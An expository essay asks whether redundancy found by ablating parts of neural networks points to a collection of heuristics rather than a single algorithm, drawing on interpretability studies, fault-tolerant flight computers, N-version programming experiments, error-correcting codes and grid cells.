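# Whether redundancy inside a neural network is compatible with a single algorithm

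## The inference from redundancy to a collection of heuristics

Functional redundancy means that more than one part of a system can support the same function, so the system may still perform the function after losing one part. Trained neural networks show a good deal of redundancy. When researchers delete a component that seemed to do an important job, the network goes on doing the job. A single procedure can also have redundant parts, and engineers include them on purpose, for example by having three computers on an aeroplane run the same program. Some writers nevertheless take redundancy in a network as a sign that it has no single procedure for its task, only a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

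Suppose two friends check a restaurant bill and both arrive at 85. If either left, the group would still know what to pay. Both friends may have added the prices digit by digit, carrying where necessary. Or one may have added while the other remembered that dinner for four at this restaurant usually comes to 85, though not when somebody orders lobster. Adding is an algorithm, a procedure with defined steps and intermediate quantities (here, the carried digits). Remembering is a heuristic, a simple rule that gives a useful answer on some inputs and no answer or a wrong one on others. The group would still have an answer after one friend left in either case, so this doesn't show whether both friends added or one of them remembered.

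### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each component takes the current vector x as input and adds its output f(x) to it, so the next component receives x + f(x). At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

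The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance copying a name from early in a sentence to the end, where the model has to produce it again. An MLP block works on one position at a time and often contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the vector. It then adds that activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers were long unsure how much a single neuron means on its own, but Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they can now understand most neurons.

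The addition matters for redundancy. If three heads each raise the score for "Mary", their contributions add up, and the total doesn't show how much came from each head. With one head removed, "Mary" may still have the highest score.

### Circuits, ablations and interchange interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit's faithfulness as

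(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, G is the whole model, C is the circuit running with everything else overwritten, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's own components overwritten. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Nothing in the formula limits a task to one circuit.

Ablation means overwriting or removing a component's output to see what changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from an example by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

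The effect of overwriting a neuron's value depends heavily on the replacement. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons' activations hardly varied from question to question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the rest of the network depended on, but apparently no information about the particular capital.

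An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of a network into another to test whether it plays the same role in both. It is a more demanding test than ablation because the experimenter can predict which new answer should appear. Yavuz asked a small model who the main character of *The Lion King* is (Simba), then copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into a run on the two-step riddle. The answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The same thing happened on 9 of 11 such two-step questions for that model, and on none with random neurons. Part of this effect is disruption, since values from an unrelated riddle also reduced the right answer's lead.

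Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer: 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in a second and 7 of 8 in a third. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so each subset may simply contain enough small effects in the same direction to change the answer, rather than implementing a rival rule.

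### What, how, and in what hardware

This dispute depends on a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982) held that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how it is physically realized. An earlier version, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976), had four levels, with mechanisms separate from hardware. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, because the rules people accept for combining prices, such as that the order of the goods must not change the total, define addition. It usually does this by adding the least significant digits first and carrying. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be using the same algorithm that the register carries out with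 wires and transistors.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models, placing the training objective at the top level, representations and processes at the middle, and weights and units at the bottom. Under this scheme, an ablation result describes the bottom level, while calling the network a collection of heuristics is a claim about the middle level. For example, a register with two adding units runs the same algorithm as a register with one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of an earlier disagreement about whether different networks learn the same algorithm to comparisons that mixed levels of this kind.

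The inference could still be right. Marr called the levels loosely coupled, so facts about hardware can be evidence about algorithms, provided an argument connects them.

### The argument from economy

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an autumn 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, states the heuristics view in full. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple, interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule, and proposes that a bag of these is a useful model of everything a network computes. It briefly suggests that this would explain redundancy, since a network would have backup attention heads if it learned similar heuristics at the same time. Quanta Magazine put the view more bluntly, describing today's models as apparently learning "scores of disconnected rules of thumb" instead of a model of the world.

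The post does not explain why redundancy should count against a single algorithm, but the argument is easy to supply. A network has a fixed number of neurons and heads. A procedure that already computes the right quantity gains nothing by computing it twice, and the second set of neurons could have been used for another task. Ordinary training also doesn't prepare a network to lose parts. Some methods do switch parts off at random, but many networks are trained without them. An efficient algorithm should therefore have no redundant parts. By contrast, rules that a network learns separately for different contexts will overlap wherever the contexts do, and training need not remove the overlap.

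This question matters to people who reason about AI systems as agents. Decision theory derives from axioms of rational choice that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Researchers disagree over whether such theories describe trained networks. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom the post quotes, wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like "a grab bag of heuristics that correlate well with obtaining high reward". Shah expected the heuristics of later systems to become more general but still not to divide naturally into an objective, a world model and a search. Shard theory, on which a trained agent's values are many context-dependent influences, is consistent with that view.

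Ku and colleagues point out that a model of ideal inference can help explain a system that only roughly approximates it, because the departures from the ideal show what needs explaining at another level. But a collection of heuristics and a true maximiser may make the same choices on everything in the training data and then differ in unfamiliar situations, so predictions about those situations depend heavily on which of them the network contains.

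### The trouble with "heuristic"

According to the post, the hypothesis's biggest weakness is that, with a large enough bag, one can decompose basically anything into heuristics that feed into one another. Column addition illustrates the problem. A child who adds on paper uses a hundred memorised facts, such as 7 + 5 = 12, and a rule for carrying. Each fact is a lookup, and so a heuristic by the post's definition, yet column addition is a very clear case of an algorithm. The post even allows that language models may search and plan, so long as heuristics implement the searching and planning. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a single algorithm, and redundancy cannot be evidence for one over the other.

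Its author answered that one part of the claim is testable, the prediction that people will be able to understand the pieces. A critic in the comments replied that this does not follow, because logic gates are easy to understand but a computer made of them is nearly impossible to understand gate by gate. The critic suggested adding limits that would make the hypothesis falsifiable, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it, or that only a small amount of information passes in and out. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to any.

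This section uses a less detailed definition, on which a network is a bag of heuristics if its competence is the sum of many separate heuristics *with no common procedure behind them*. The two friends who each remember something different about restaurant prices fit this definition. Column addition does not, because every sum uses the same carrying step and no single memorised fact answers the whole problem.

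### How probable are spares under one algorithm?

With the claim in that form, the inference becomes a question of likelihoods. Write R for the observation of redundancy, H for the bag of heuristics and A for a single algorithm. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | R) / P(A | R) = [P(R | H) / P(R | A)] × [P(H) / P(A)].

Observing redundancy multiplies the odds in favor of heuristics by how many times more probable redundancy is under heuristics than under a single algorithm. Suppose the odds start even and a bag of heuristics would show redundancy nine times in ten. If a single algorithm would show it only one time in ten, the probability of the bag rises to 90%. If a single algorithm would show it eight times in ten, the probability rises only to about 53%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities. The argument from economy therefore requires showing that P(R | A), the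 probability of redundancy under a single algorithm, is low, as well as that heuristics would explain redundancy.

There are decent reasons to think that a network implementing a single algorithm could well be redundant. Marr noted that one algorithm may be slightly less efficient than another but more robust, so economy is not the only thing that makes a procedure good. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is the usual mathematical pressure toward small networks, but it does not favor one neuron over two copies, at least in a simple case. A neuron with input weights w and output vector v contributes v · max(0, w·x). Two neurons with input weights w/√2 and output vectors v/√2 each contribute half as much, so their sum is the same. The penalty is |w|² + |v|² in both cases. Weight decay therefore does not push a network that starts with the work split between two neurons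 toward putting it all in one.

The remaining argument from economy is that the second neuron could have done something else. But the best support for the heuristics view weakens the inference from redundancy to heuristics. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, guesses that people form compact, general models because their working memory, speed and energy are limited, whereas a network with many parameters can store an enormous number of specific rules. That seems right, but a network with that much capacity can also store a second copy of a general procedure.

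*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that many different settings of a network's parameters implement the same function, and that singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, predicts more of this degeneracy in networks that generalise well. If so, one might expect more redundancy where there is a good general algorithm, whereas the economy argument predicts less. This inference is loose, though, because a network can have degenerate parameters without having backup components. For example, one can often double the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without creating a backup for anything.

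P(R | H) is also less certain than it looks. A collection of heuristics would have no redundancy if each rule covered inputs that no other rule covered. For example, deleting one entry from a memorised multiplication table removes only that product.

Other observations distinguish the two views much better. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. That gap would be very surprising if the model used an exact counting procedure, unless something downstream of the count distorted the answer.

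None of this is evidence *for* a single algorithm. If redundancy is about equally probable on both views, it doesn't favour either, and the example of the aeroplane's computers only blocks the inference from redundancy to heuristics. Positive evidence for a single algorithm has to come from elsewhere, and it can be hard to get. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms each matched a network's internal computation perfectly under interchange interventions. The two views also don't cover every possibility. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) presents evidence for heuristics but allows that exact computation may exist alongside them in the same model.

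### Four kinds of overlap

"Redundancy" is too coarse a term to take the argument much further, and some biologists split it in two. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, uses "redundancy" for interchangeable elements and "degeneracy" for different elements that support the same function. Neural networks need a finer division, because different parts that support the same function may or may not belong to one procedure. Four possibilities need separate names, and the restaurant bill can illustrate all of them.

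*Replicated copies* carry out the same steps on the same information and are interchangeable, as when two friends each add up all of the same column of numbers.

*Coded parts* compute different quantities within one scheme that combines them. One friend adds up the food and gets 62, another adds up the drinks and gets 23, and a third adds up everything and gets 85. If any one of these figures is lost, it can be worked out from the other two, even though each friend did a different sum.

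*Counterweights* are components that oppose each other while the network is intact. For example, on a restaurant bill of 85, one friend always proposes a tip of 10 and another always haggles it down to 5, so the table pays 90. If the first friend leaves, there is no tip to reduce, and the total drops to 85. It falls by 5 rather than the 10 that friend proposed, as if someone else had made up the difference. In a network, this can be mistaken for self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated earlier one.

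*Distinct heuristics* reach the same answer by different steps or from different cues. For example, two friends might estimate the bill for a dinner for four, one by remembering what such a dinner usually costs and the other by doubling the price of the main courses. Their estimates agree on ordinary nights, but they make errors on different nights.

Of the four, only distinct heuristics would support the inference, but we would expect an answer to survive an ablation at least sometimes with any of them. Inspecting the parts for differences does not settle the question either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, while Rai and colleagues found that a single faithful circuit can combine two separate mechanisms.

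## Copied computers and independently written programs

Replicated copies are the easiest of the four kinds of overlap to study, because engineers build them on purpose and record their reasons. The theory goes back to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in January 1952 and published in 1956. He asked how a machine could give reliable answers when each of its parts sometimes fails. One solution was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the answer most of them gave.

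### A majority vote among three copies

Engineers call this triple modular redundancy when it uses three machines or circuits. *Computers in Spaceflight*, James Tomayko's history of NASA's computers, describes an early example, the triplicated circuits in the Saturn rockets' guidance computer.

Suppose each machine answers yes or no and is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when at least two machines are wrong. There are three ways to pick exactly two wrong machines, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

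3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so the vote is wrong about once in 3,400 answers instead of once in 100. (If p is above one half, voting makes things worse.)

The formula assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, the failure rate becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). When ε and p are both 0.01, this is about 0.0103, slightly worse than a single machine with no voter. Von Neumann considered long chains of votes, in which each vote feeds the next. If ε is one sixth or more, errors build up along the chain until the output is no better than a coin toss. Below one sixth, the error rate can settle at a stable level, for example about 10% when each voter fails 8% of the time.

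The other assumption is that the machines fail independently, which is much easier to violate than it looks. In a more elaborate scheme, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and periodically corrected errors by taking majority votes among groups of three wires. After each vote the output wire splits into three, and those three always agree, even when the vote was wrong, so a second vote among them would correct nothing. The design therefore has to shuffle the wires between rounds so that each group contains wires from different votes.

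Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. Even a small share of these failures undoes much of the benefit of voting. Suppose each machine still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures hit all three machines together. The vote then fails with a probability of about 0.00124, four times the figure for independent failures. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.001, the rate of the shared failures.

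Whether copies share a failure depends mostly on where the fault is. An internal fault arises inside one copy, such as when a component wears out or a stray particle flips a bit, and the other copies are usually unaffected. A design fault is a mistake in the procedure itself, so every copy has it and will fail on the same inputs.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its main computer steered using data from two inertial reference systems, which measure a vehicle's orientation and movement. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a standby, ready to take over if the main computer detected a failure. The standby offered the same kind of protection as an extra copy does, although the system did not use voting.

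According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in a calculation that aligned the units before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for some 40 seconds into the flight so that the team could quickly restart a countdown interrupted late. Ariane 5 inherited this feature without needing it. The calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition.

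The standby unit failed first. Its program raised an error and, as the specification required, shut down the processor. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit's last output was a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke up.

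The board described both units as healthy when they switched off. It attributed the decision to shut them down to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down the affected unit makes sense after a random failure, because its twin is very probably fine, but if the fault is in the design, the twin has the same flaw and is receiving nearly the same input.

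The flaw also did not show up in normal use, and the two copies would have agreed on every Ariane 4 flight. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed those values could not get large enough, which was true on Ariane 4. Nobody tested the units against the new rocket's trajectory.

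### Different teams, one specification

N-version programming replaces the copies with N programs, each written by a separate team to the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with rules that isolate the teams from one another and requirements meant to make their designs differ.

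The method was expensive, and engineers mostly reserved it for systems where a failure could kill people. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Two programs can't produce a majority, so the system disconnected when their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways used a similar pair for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the outputs differed. The cost has since dropped, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with language models that write many versions of a program cheaply.

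Separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to evaluate 15 geometric conditions from simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It also had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a 28th program, which earlier work had tested on several million cases.

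Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas we would expect about 126 such inputs from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than the totals suggest. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325. The two students worked on opposite sides of the country, so copying is a poor explanation.

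Two of the faults help to explain how this happens. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the mistake interacted differently with the rest of each program, but the first version failed whenever the second did. Four students also assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. That error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made two versions fail on the same input only eight times. Programs that shared a misconception therefore did not always share many failures.

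Using different programs still helped. In the published counts, a single version failed on average about 700 times in a million. Over all possible groups of three versions, at least two members failed together about 37 times in a million, compared with about one in a million if the failures had been independent. Voting among different programs therefore cut failures roughly 19-fold, which is worthwhile but far less than the cut of more than 600-fold expected under independence.

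Proponents of the method strongly criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. The experiment was limited in that the programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. The students also worked in isolation and were not required to use different designs, as they would be in Avizienis's process, so a more deliberate effort at diversity might do better. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly conclude in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that the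 method clearly brings some gain in reliability, but that there is no agreement on how large the gain is.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

A simple piece of probability accounts for much of this. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written a program to some specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. Now pick two of the programmers at random. The probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)², because the choice of one programmer has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over the inputs gives

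P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs by randomly chosen programmers will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have never met.

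Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

Even an amount that small matters when failures are rare, because the square of a low average failure rate is tiny. In another of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, but two random programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would under independence. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the 5 needed under independence. If most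 programmers get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

Copies fit into the same formula as an extreme case. If everybody writes the same program, θ(x) is 1 on the inputs that defeat it and 0 elsewhere, so θ² equals θ, and two programs fail together exactly as often as one fails. Independent failure is at the other extreme, with θ the same on every input. Real programs by separate teams lie in between. (The formula is about averages, so a particular pair might still have no failures in common.)

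The two friends who estimate the restaurant bill by different methods can also both be wrong at once, since an expensive bottle of wine makes both estimates too low. Parts that work differently can still fail together because of something in the problem they are solving.

### Four copies and a backup on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle used both strategies. During ascent and descent, four computers ran identical software on the same inputs. *Computers in Spaceflight* explains that the vote took place in the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces, because a single voting device could itself break. Each computer sent its commands to the actuators, and three working computers physically overpowered a faulty fourth.

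The clocks in the four copies ran at very slightly different speeds, so their programs soon drifted out of step. Engineers solved this by making each computer signal the others whenever it took an input, delivered an output or moved to a new part of the program, and then wait up to four milliseconds for matching signals. The computers also compared a summary of their latest outputs about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed.

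This protected the Shuttle well against internal faults. On the first free flight of the test vehicle *Enterprise*, one computer failed just as the vehicle separated from its carrier aircraft, and the crew landed safely. Projections for aircraft with similar systems had estimated that three computers would lead to three losses in a million flights and four computers to four losses in a billion. But a bug in the common software could make four computers fail as easily as three. NASA therefore had the crew switch off a failed computer by hand, because an error common to all the computers might have caused an automatic system to shut down the whole set. On Ariane 5, by contrast, each unit's software switched off its own processor.

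A fifth computer ran different software. IBM wrote the primary program and Rockwell was responsible for the backup. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls the two "essentially independent". NASA considered having programmers with no contact with the first team write a complete second version, but judged it too expensive. Instead, a "semi-isolated" team wrote a simpler program that could get the Shuttle safely to orbit or back to the ground if a pilot pressed a button.

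Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the isolation turned out to be incomplete. To save money, the people checking the backup reused data from the primary system wherever they could. In one test case the two programs gave very similar results, and both were wrong. The error would not have mattered much in flight, but afterwards the team did more checks of its own.

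A few hours before the first launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary system, which revealed a timing error in the primary. Chevers adds that the mission could have gone ahead safely even with the error. John Garman, of NASA's Shuttle software division, thought the backup had probably done more harm than good, because it took pressure off the primary system's developers and forced compromises to make two very different operating systems work together.

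### What shared failures reveal about the parts

Parts of a redundant system that fail together are not necessarily copies. In Knight and Leveson's data, versions 12 and 14 failed on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed. But version 12 also failed on another 356 inputs and version 14 on another 1,297, and version 7 got all of those right. The three look like the same program if only version 7's failures are examined, so an investigator trying to infer how a system was built from its failures needs to compare two parts on every input where either one failed.

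Parts can fail separately without being different. When one of the *Enterprise*'s computers broke down and the others continued, all of them were running the same software. Ablating a component of a neural network causes the same sort of internal fault.

Disagreement between undamaged parts is better evidence that they are not copies. If two intact parts receive the same input and one is right while the other is wrong, they cannot be exact copies, unless the difference comes from timing, as with the Shuttle's clocks, or from rounding. In an earlier experiment, programs that did the same arithmetic in a different order got slightly different results and seemed to have failed, so Knight and Leveson gave all 27 students the same routine for comparing numbers.

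Even clear evidence that the parts differ would not show that they are heuristics. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, each student wrote a different program, and the programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. But each one was a complete procedure for the task, and six made no mistakes in a million tests.

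## Error-correcting codes, whose parts differ but serve one scheme

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. The simplest, the three-fold repetition code, uses copies and a majority vote, as many flight computers do. The sender transmits the bit 1 as 111, and a receiver who gets 101 reads it as 1. The code corrects any single error in a group of three, but it triples the length of every message. More efficient codes use extra symbols that are not copies.

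### Hamming's seven bits

In 1950 Richard Hamming introduced a code that protects four data bits with three extra bits, called parity bits. The sender sets each parity bit to 0 or 1 so that its group of bits contains an even number of 1s. If one bit in the group flips, the count becomes odd, so the receiver can detect the error but not locate it. Hamming's code uses three overlapping groups, and the combination of odd and even counts shows which bit flipped.

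The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, and the parity bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. For the data 1011, the three groups in the table below require parity bits of 0, 1 and 0, so the sender transmits 0110011. If the fifth bit flips on the way, the receiver gets 0110111.

| Positions in the group | Bits sent | Bits received | Count of 1s received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | odd (1) |
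| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | even (0) |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | odd (1) |

Read from top to bottom, the checks give 101, which is 5 in binary, so the receiver flips the fifth bit back.

The three checks compute different things, and none could replace another, but a single rule generates all three. The rule uses each position's number written in three-digit binary. The top check covers the positions whose first digit is 1, the middle check those whose second digit is 1, and the bottom check those whose last digit is 1. Together the checks have eight possible results, one for each position where an error could occur and one for no error.

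If each bit flips with probability 0.01, four unprotected bits contain an error about 3.9% of the time. Hamming's code reduces this to about 0.2% using seven bits, and repetition reduces it to about 0.12% using twelve. When two bits flip, though, Hamming's code can add another error. If the fifth and sixth bits both flip, the checks give 011, and the receiver flips the third bit, which was correct.

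Suppose a researcher who had never heard of the code studied it the way people study trained networks. Ablation would reveal plenty of redundancy, because the message can still be recovered after deleting any one or two positions. But comparing positions across all 16 possible messages would reveal no copies, since any two positions agree on exactly half of the messages, as unrelated bits would. Even groups of three show no pattern. The dependence first appears in groups of four, such as positions 4 to 7, which always contain an even number of 1s. The researcher could easily mistake the positions for seven unrelated parts that happen to support the same message. A better clue that they belong to one scheme is that only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings ever occur.

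### Spare remainders

A redundant residue code does something similar for numbers. It stores a number as its remainders under more divisors than are needed to identify it. For the numbers from 0 to 14, the divisors 3 and 5 are enough, because each number leaves a different pair of remainders. With 7 and 11 added as spares, the code stores 8 as (2, 3, 1, 8).

Suppose an error changes the second remainder from 3 to 4. The smallest number with remainders (2, 4, 1, 8) is 239, which is out of range, so at least one remainder must be wrong. We can find the error by leaving out each remainder in turn and computing the smallest number that fits the other three. Leaving out the first gives 239, the third 74 and the fourth 29. Only leaving out the second gives a number in range, 8.

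This works for any single error. Two different numbers in the range differ by at most 14. If they had the same remainder under two of the divisors, their difference would be a multiple of both, and so at least 15. So they differ in at least three of the four remainders. After one error, the stored remainders differ from those of the true number in one place and from those of every other number in at least two.

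One remainder is not enough to identify a number. For example, a remainder of 2 under the divisor 3 fits 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Distinct heuristics are different, because each gives a complete answer, though it may be wrong. The remainders can still be added separately. To add 5, which the code stores as (2, 0, 5, 5), to 8, one adds the remainders under each divisor, without carrying between them, and gets (1, 3, 6, 2), the code for 13. The spare remainders still protect the result as long as it stays in range. Some trained networks also add using remainders, though that alone does not mean that they use them to correct errors.

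### Grid cells

Rats and other mammals have neurons, called grid cells, that represent location in a similar way. Each grid cell fires at many places arranged in a regular lattice, so its activity alone cannot show which of those places the animal is in. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains that grid cells form groups, called modules, whose lattices have different spacings, and that several modules together can identify a single place.

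A rat on a straight track might have four grid-cell modules with spacings of 30, 50, 70 and 110 centimetres. After 80 centimetres, it would be 20 centimetres past the last grid point of the first module, and 30, 10 and 80 centimetres past those of the others. In tens of centimetres, these are the remainders of 8 from the example above. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) analyses properties of this representation, and *From A to Z*, a paper on the role of grid cells in navigation, credits such analyses with showing that the cells can function as a residue number system. The capacity of such a system grows much faster than the number of modules.

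Real grid spacings are not whole numbers without common factors. But Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that the choice of spacings is critical only when the neurons are noiseless. With noise and a realistic number of modules, even random spacings come close to the best possible capacity.

The modules have spare capacity because together they could distinguish positions over a far larger range than a rat ever covers. Most combinations of their readings therefore correspond to nowhere the rat could be. *Grid cells generate an analog error-correcting code for singularly precise neural computation* (Sreenivasan and Fiete, 2011) calculated how accurately an ideal observer could estimate location from noisy grid cells. The estimates were far more accurate than those from known codes for sensation and movement, and a simple neural network could correct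 the errors. Sreenivasan and Fiete concluded that the brain contains powerful error-correcting codes and may exploit them, but they did not show that it does.

*Size Matters* also recounts recordings showing that grid cells accumulate errors as a rodent crosses open ground, and that encounters with walls reduce these errors. The errors may accumulate because the code cannot detect a mistake that affects all the modules consistently. If the animal overestimates its speed, every module may shift by the same distance, producing a valid code for the wrong place. In the example, (2, 3, 1, 8) would become (0, 4, 2, 9), the code for 9. This is a common-cause failure, even though no two modules are copies. Correcting it takes information from outside the code, such as the sight of a wall. *Place cells dynamically refine grid cell activities to reduce error accumulation* (Fernandez-Leon, Uysal and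 Ji, 2022) presents a model in which this information comes from place cells, neurons that encode location using the senses.

### Reliable networks from unreliable neurons

These codes protect a stored value, but neurons still have to correct the errors. If those neurons are unreliable too, this is the problem von Neumann faced with faulty voters. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) solved it for artificial neurons that fail in two ways. A neuron outputs zero instead of its correct value with probability p, and every output also contains random noise with standard deviation σ.

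Repetition corrects the errors caused by neurons that output zero. Because neurons output continuous values, the construction takes the median of three copies instead of a majority vote, and it computes that median with equally faulty neurons. Nesting the construction inside itself repeatedly can make errors arbitrarily rare, provided p is below about 3.7%.

It copes much less well with noise. Averaging N copies only reduces the noise to σ/√N, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred neurons. For noise Zlokapa and colleagues therefore adapted the grid code. A group of neurons stores a value x as phases φ₁, φ₂, …, where φⱼ is the remainder of x under the divisor λⱼ, divided by λⱼ. To decode the phases, the network gives every candidate value x a score,

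Σⱼ cos[2π(x/λⱼ − φⱼ)],

and selects the highest. Each term is 1 if the candidate fits that phase perfectly and lower if it doesn't. With the corrupted remainders (2, 4, 1, 8), the right answer, 8, scores 3.31 out of a possible 4, and the runner-up, 9, scores 1.96. The network then applies the neuron's ordinary function to the decoded value and encodes the result again, so it corrects errors at every step of a calculation.

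The number of phases needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability, so going from one error in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles it. However, the number rises steeply with σ. By combining the two methods, Zlokapa and colleagues proved that if p and σ are below certain thresholds, faulty neurons can carry out a logical calculation of any length with an arbitrarily small probability of error. The number of neurons needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the calculation.

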